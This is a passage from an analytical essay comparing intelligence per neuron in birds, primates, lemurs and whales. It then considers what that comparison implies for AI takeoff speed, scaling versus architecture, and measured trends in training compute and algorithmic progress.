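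Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) tested a more extreme case in *The lemur baseline*, giving the battery to three species of lemur, including up to 15 grey mouse lemurs. A mouse lemur has a 1.6 cubic centimetre brain with about 22 million cortical neurons. A chimpanzee has more than 300 times as many. Yet the lemurs, monkeys and apes did not differ significantly in their overall scores on the social tasks. The apes did better than mouse lemurs on the physical tasks, mainly because of the spatial tasks and one that required raking in food with a stick. Mouse lemurs did not differ significantly from apes on the quantity tasks.

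If the social scores are taken at face value, mouse lemurs have hundreds of times as much intelligence per cortical neuron as chimpanzees. Fichtel and colleagues do not conclude that lemurs are as intelligent as apes. They note that some fish and insects can also compare quantities, so the quantity tasks may be too easy to reveal differences. Other tasks were too hard or unsuited to the animals. No lemur copied the solution a person demonstrated, and mouse lemurs followed a person's gaze upwards in only 11 per cent of trials, less often than lemurs looked up without any cue.

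This weakens the case for equality between ravens and apes, since a similar score on an insensitive task is poor evidence of equal intelligence. Ravens did worst on the spatial tasks, which best separate the larger-brained primates from the lemurs. That may not reflect a real weakness, though, because ravens hide food and find it again in the wild. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food. *NSF Workshop Report*, a 2025 review of research on animal intelligence, more cautiously describes crows' abilities as comparable to those of some primates.

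### Working memory and self-control

Tests of a single ability can match the conditions more closely. In *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, Balakhonov and Rose (2017) tested working memory, which holds information for short periods while an animal uses it. They trained two carrion crows for about ten months on a task that other researchers had given to macaques. A crow saw two to five coloured squares, which disappeared briefly and reappeared with one colour changed. It earned a reward by pecking the changed square.

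The crows chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time with two squares, 82 per cent with three, 76 per cent with four and 57 per cent with five. Balakhonov and Rose put the crows' capacity at about four items, similar to the macaques'. A carrion crow has about 0.7 billion pallial neurons, compared with 0.8 billion in a long-tailed macaque and 1.7 billion in a rhesus macaque, the two species used in the earlier work. On this measure, crows do at least as well per pallial neuron as monkeys.

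However, humans also hold only about four items in working memory, though they have more than 20 times as many pallial neurons as a crow. Working memory capacity is closely related to intelligence among individual people, but two species with the same capacity are clearly not always equally intelligent. The estimates also vary with the method. In other experiments, rhesus macaques held about two items and pigeons held one or two.

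Self-control is even harder to compare. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) reviewed experiments in which an animal could take a reward immediately or wait for a better one. In exchange tasks, the animal must hold off eating a piece of food until it can trade it for something better. In accumulation tasks, food piles up within reach until the animal starts to eat. Both require the animal to keep resisting temptation, while other tasks require only one choice between a small reward now and a larger one later. The review found bird studies for only five corvid and three parrot species, and very few studies that compared birds with primates. Differences in procedure could therefore hide a real difference between species or create a false one.

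The evidence is broader for a simpler kind of self-control, the ability to stop a tempting movement. In the detour test, an animal must go around a barrier to reach food instead of heading straight for it. Birds and primates with more pallial neurons tend to do better, but the analysis that found this did not rule out shared ancestry as the cause. A few groups of close relatives with both high counts and high scores could produce the trend even if neuron count had no effect on performance.

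### Whales, packing density and signal speed

Pilot whales are a well-known challenge to the idea that more neurons mean more intelligence. Sampling from brain slices gives the long-finned pilot whale 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with 21 billion in humans. But the isotropic fractionator, the method used for the bird counts, gives 11.9 billion for the short-finned pilot whale, a close relative, and 16.3 billion for humans. An estimate based on brain mass gives the long-finned species 14 billion.

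If the lower figures are correct, pilot whales do not have more cortical neurons than humans, but they still have at least 1.6 times as many as chimpanzees. It is far from obvious that they are more intelligent than chimpanzees. Until researchers settle the counts and find a fair way to compare the animals' abilities, they cannot use pilot whales to judge how much intelligence per neuron varies.

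The neurobiologists Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth argue that a brain's capacity to process information depends on how many neurons it has, how densely they are packed, and how quickly signals travel along their fibres. Whales have widely spaced neurons and slow signals, so they may get less processing capacity from a large number of neurons. Birds' neurons are packed closely, so signals travel shorter distances. *Bird brains*, a commentary on brain size and cognition, likewise suggests that this may allow faster processing.

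On this view, there is no reason to expect equal intelligence per neuron. The macaw's neurons are more densely packed than the squirrel monkey's, which should favour the macaw if signals travel equally fast in both. If the two are equally intelligent, something else in the monkey's brain must make up for the wider spacing, such as faster signals or a better arrangement of neurons.

### Neuron number and innovation in birds

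Comparisons among birds suggest that the number of neurons matters more to intelligence than their density. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* notes that species with more pallial neurons innovate more. The evidence comes from more than 4,400 reports of wild birds eating new foods or finding food in new ways, published in 204 ornithology journals between 1960 and 2020. Biologists compared these reports with neuron counts for 99 species, adjusting for how closely related the species were and how much researchers had studied each one.

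Neuron counts in the pallium, and to a lesser extent the cerebellum, predicted innovation better than counts in the brainstem. This supports giving pallial neurons more weight without ignoring the cerebellum. Birds with more densely packed neurons innovated less, but they also tend to have smaller brains with fewer neurons. This suggests that dense packing cannot make up for a low neuron count, though it does not show that dense packing is harmful.

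Like McCaslin's survey, this work relied on reports of behaviour in the wild, but it covered far more species and did not depend on raters' impressions. It makes a link between neuron count and flexible behaviour in birds much more credible than data on four animals could. But it covered only birds, so it cannot show whether a bird's neuron contributes as much to intelligence as a monkey's.

A comparison of apes, corvids and pigeons across five areas of cognition came closer to addressing that question. It concluded that neuron count poorly predicts how well an animal performs, but may predict how quickly it learns and how well it adapts a rule to a new situation. The primate battery could easily miss such differences because it measures whether animals solve a task spontaneously. Fichtel and colleagues propose training animals to a set standard, such as 80 per cent correct, and comparing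 how they learn. Doing this with macaws and squirrel monkeys would test intelligence per neuron more directly than the survey did, though researchers would still have to decide which neurons to count.

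## What the comparison implies for AI progress and takeoff

Even a precise measurement of how macaws and squirrel monkeys compare would be several steps away from a conclusion about AI. The comparison bears on a dispute about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast and how abrupt takeoff will be, and the answer depends partly on whether AI improves mainly through larger systems or through better designs. The argument that leads from parrots to AI has five steps:

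1. Birds and primates evolved high intelligence separately.
2. They are about equally intelligent neuron for neuron.
3. So more than one brain architecture works.
4. So workable architectures are easy to find once there are enough neurons.
5. So the ability of AI systems will depend more on scale than on design.

AI Impacts said that similar performance in birds and primates would show that more than one architecture works. It considered it more speculative that workable architectures are easy to find, and it did not argue for the final conclusion about AI.

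### More than one architecture works

Anatomy provides good evidence that bird and primate intelligence evolved separately. The evidence that the two are equally intelligent per neuron is much weaker, because it rests on ratings of four animals and the result changes with which neurons are counted. But more than one architecture can work even if they are not equally efficient. If a parrot needed twice as many neurons as a monkey to do the same things, its architecture would still work. Equality matters for the later steps of the argument, which require that the choice of architecture makes little difference.

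AI Impacts acknowledged that the older brain structures that birds and primates share might support thinking in ways that a differently organised brain could not match. It considered this less likely because octopuses are also clever and share no brain structures with vertebrates.

The mammalian cerebellum could be a more striking example of flexibility, because it differs from the neocortex far more than the bird pallium does, in both its cell types and their arrangement. If the cerebellum took over some of the neocortex's work as mammal brains grew, then very different kinds of tissue can support thinking. AI Impacts also considered the possibility that the extra cerebellar neurons in large mammal brains are a poor use of space.

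### Why a second lineage is better evidence

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out a gap in this reasoning. Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Anyone who wonders how hard it was for intelligence to evolve will still be living on one of those planets. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

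Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts human intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably not find it on Earth, so its presence is evidence that it evolves fairly easily. Human intelligence gives no such evidence, because people would find it on their planet however unlikely it was to evolve.

A second intelligent lineage is more like echolocation, since humans could have existed without clever birds. Shulman and Bostrom's echolocation example applies equally well to birds. In the bird version, two hypotheses start out equally likely: a separate lineage reaches bird-level intelligence on 1 per cent of planets that have observers, or on all of them. Finding such a lineage on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

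That calculation relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers in some class. A rival approach adds the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Human existence alone is then overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Clever birds add very little, so the parrots matter most to people who reject the self-indication assumption. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to settling a question about evolution with so little reference to the evidence.

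Birds are evidence about only part of the path to human intelligence. The common ancestor of birds and primates already had a brain, and any extraordinary luck before that point would have benefited both lineages. Octopuses cover more of the path, since their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. But that creature already had a simple nervous system, which could have been very unlikely to evolve. All these animals also evolved on the same planet, so the same lucky events could have helped more than one lineage. The extinction of the dinosaurs, for instance, may have cleared the way for both large-brained birds and large-brained mammals.

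We also cannot learn from birds how hard it is to get from their level of intelligence to a human's. No living lineage except ours has made that transition, but this is weak evidence that it is hard, because the first species to make it may prevent others from following. The transition could still include a hard step, an evolutionary change so improbable that it would never happen on most planets like Earth.

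The timing of evolution limits how many hard steps there could have been. The economist Robin Hanson compared these steps to locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. In the rare successful attempts, each very hard lock takes about the same time, no matter how hard it is, and a similar amount of time is left at the end. Earth probably had about 1.1 billion habitable years left when humans appeared. If there were seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of Earth-like planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early.

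Shulman and Bostrom infer that there has been at most one hard step since humans and chimpanzees diverged about six million years ago. In his talk, Shulman said there had probably been no more than one since the first primates. But even one hard step would defeat the argument, because an AI system as capable as a macaw could then be far from one as capable as a person.

### Whether working designs are easy to find

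Two successful designs are weak evidence of how easy it is to find one, because nobody knows how many designs failed. Neurons use a lot of energy, so natural selection would tend to eliminate a lineage that kept enlarging a badly organised brain. The large brains that exist today are therefore mostly ones whose designs worked.

Something that evolves easily may also take engineers a lot of computation to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's animals have about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons between them. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could avoid much of this computation, since evolution was not selecting specifically for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this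 would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

A design that works in a small brain may also fail in a large one. Shulman and Bostrom raise this doubt about crows and octopuses, which they compare to chess programs that beat any human but cannot easily be adapted to anything else. Shulman suggests that an architecture that scales well could have been an early hard step that nobody would notice today.

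Scaling up usually requires design changes. A web service that grows to a thousand times as many users needs repeated changes just to keep its parts working. Such changes may be routine, and if they were all that separated a mouse's brain from a human's, it would be fair to call the human brain a scaled-up mouse brain. But they are routine for engineers partly because engineers understand how the parts fit together. Evolution changes a brain gradually, and every intermediate version has to work. Training a neural network involves a similar constraint, which is one reason developers usually train a larger network from scratch instead of enlarging a smaller one.

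### From neurons to computing power

Scott Alexander drew stronger conclusions in a 2019 Slate Star Codex post. He saw no particular reason for AI developers to imitate the columns of the primate cortex, since birds did just as well with a different structure. He also suggested that if AI systems ever did the same thing as animal brains, their abilities might grow roughly in proportion to available computing power, which he expected to rise tenfold every 5 to 12 years.

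The advice against copying the cortex is reasonable, since it only requires that more than one architecture works. But the survey doesn't support a proportional relationship. It compared only two sizes of brain, and scores on its ten-point scale are not amounts of intelligence, so we can't tell from them whether a macaw is twice as intelligent as a grey parrot or only slightly more so.

Alexander returned to the subject in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, which asked why extra neurons should help at all. Storing more facts doesn't seem to explain it, because a typical intelligence test asks people to spot a pattern in a minute or less, and practicing thousands of such puzzles does not turn an ordinary person into a genius. His best guess was that brains and artificial networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so each neuron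 has to help represent several. More neurons would reduce this overlap and let the network search for an answer more accurately.

A friend of Alexander's added that a network with more parts than it needs finds a good solution sooner, because it can reach one in many different ways. A network that is too small can get worse at one problem as it gets better at another. The friend also thought the parts did not have to be neurons, since other systems with enough adjustable pieces can represent equally complicated patterns. These ideas explain how scale could matter across very different designs, but neither Alexander nor his friend tested them on brains.

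Alexander treated neurons in a brain as loosely equivalent to an AI model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. But most parameters set the strength of a connection between artificial neurons, so a parameter is more like a synapse, the junction between two neurons, than like a neuron. Converting neurons into computing power is also difficult, because the estimates that Shulman and Bostrom cite for simulating one neuron range from a few operations per second to more than a billion, depending on how much detail the simulation includes.

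The amount of computation used to train a model, known as training compute, depends on data as well as size. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, use a common approximation:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A model with twice the parameters and half the training data needs the same training compute, so even within AI, size is not a measure of compute. A neuron count, like a parameter count, leaves out how much data the system has learned from.

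### How much AI progress comes from compute

Measurements of AI systems are more direct evidence about scale and design than any comparison of animals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or roughly tenfold every 17 months. This is much faster than Alexander expected in 2019. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year.

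*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, and only modestly to shared algorithmic progress and developers' own techniques. Greater efficiency did, however, make less advanced models much cheaper. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives software a larger role. In it, Anson Ho guesses that better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

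Ho found that estimate hard to reconcile with how models are built. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model about a million times as efficient, yet their architectures are not very different. He suggested that much of the gain came from better training data and that some design changes bring larger gains at larger scales.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with two architectures. The older one, the LSTM, reads text in order and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can relate all the words in a passage to one another directly, and it became the basis of modern language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times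 as much to reach a harder one. The team projected that it would need about 77 times as much for the largest models of 2017.

Most of the other design changes the team tested, including new activation functions and optimisers, improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, with no sign of larger gains at larger scales. In the team's projection for 2023, all the changes together made training 3,360 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. For small models, the total gain may have been only about twentyfold.

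These results partly support the idea that scale matters more than design, since most design choices hardly mattered and the most important one helped mainly because compute grew. But they also show that two architectures can perform fairly similarly at a small scale and very differently at a large one. The bird comparison could not have detected a difference of this kind, because the larger animals in its survey had only twice as many neurons as the smaller ones.

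The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the team extended the trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning. Other estimates do not settle the matter because they generally assume that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption for lack of data to test it.

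Patel and Han compared the effects of data and design by training models that combined typical designs and datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These figures leave out the switch to the Transformer, which came earlier. Patel and Han also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure of what design contributed, because AI developers could not have used more compute without the many design changes that stopped large training runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long.

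### The gap between humans and other apes

Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees but have achieved vastly more. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether this is a reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. For example, a jump in computer chess in 2007 equaled a little over five years of earlier progress.

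AI Impacts gives three reasons to doubt that a modest increase in hardware would make as much difference to AI as tripling the size of the brain may have made between chimpanzees and humans. One is that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so chimpanzees don't show what a brain of their size could do. A developer aiming for those abilities might get a system the size of a chimpanzee's brain that was humanlike but somewhat less capable, and so would see the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

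Humans may also owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets groups share discoveries and build on them. If extra hardware helps that much, developers should already be using a lot of it well before they reach human-level AI. The rapid growth in training compute fits that prediction. AI Impacts found the case for a jump weak but thought further research could strengthen it, such as by showing that individual humans are far better than apes at abilities evolution was selecting for.

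How special human brains are is a separate question from how much architecture matters for AI, so architecture could matter a lot even if human brains are merely enlarged ape brains. Suppose a small change in wiring gave humans language and accounts for most of their success. Human brains would then be almost the same as those of other apes, yet a small change in architecture might transform an AI system. Alternatively, language might depend mostly on a general ability to learn and a culture to learn from. In that case, it could be crucial without requiring any special architecture.

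### Why takeoff could still be fast or slow

Even if AI ability depends mainly on scale, takeoff could be slow or fast. Progress might follow the growth of computing power fairly smoothly, at a pace set by the supply of chips and electricity. But if workable designs are easy to find, many developers could advance quickly once they had enough hardware, and then run many copies of the resulting systems. AI Impacts doubts that copying alone would cause a jump, because each new system would normally replace one that was only slightly worse.

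In the fastest scenarios, AI systems improve AI software, which lets them improve it faster still. According to Ho, progress can keep accelerating without more hardware if doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho thinks they understate how fast software has improved, which makes sustained acceleration more likely, but also that they attribute to research some gains that came from growing compute, which makes it less likely. On balance he expects compute to be a strong constraint, and he gives about a 15 per cent chance to software becoming 100,000 times as efficient within a year.

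Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why the same evidence could support either view. If past improvements depended on growing compute, progress on fixed hardware should be slower than the historical record suggests. But larger computers may also make new kinds of algorithm worth using. Automated researchers with access to those computers could find many such algorithms quickly, in which case past progress would be a poor guide to how much they could achieve.

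Automated researchers would also need to work together. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. If humans achieved what they did largely by finding better ways to share knowledge, the speed of takeoff may likewise depend on how well AI systems cooperate, which neither neuron counts nor training compute can measure.
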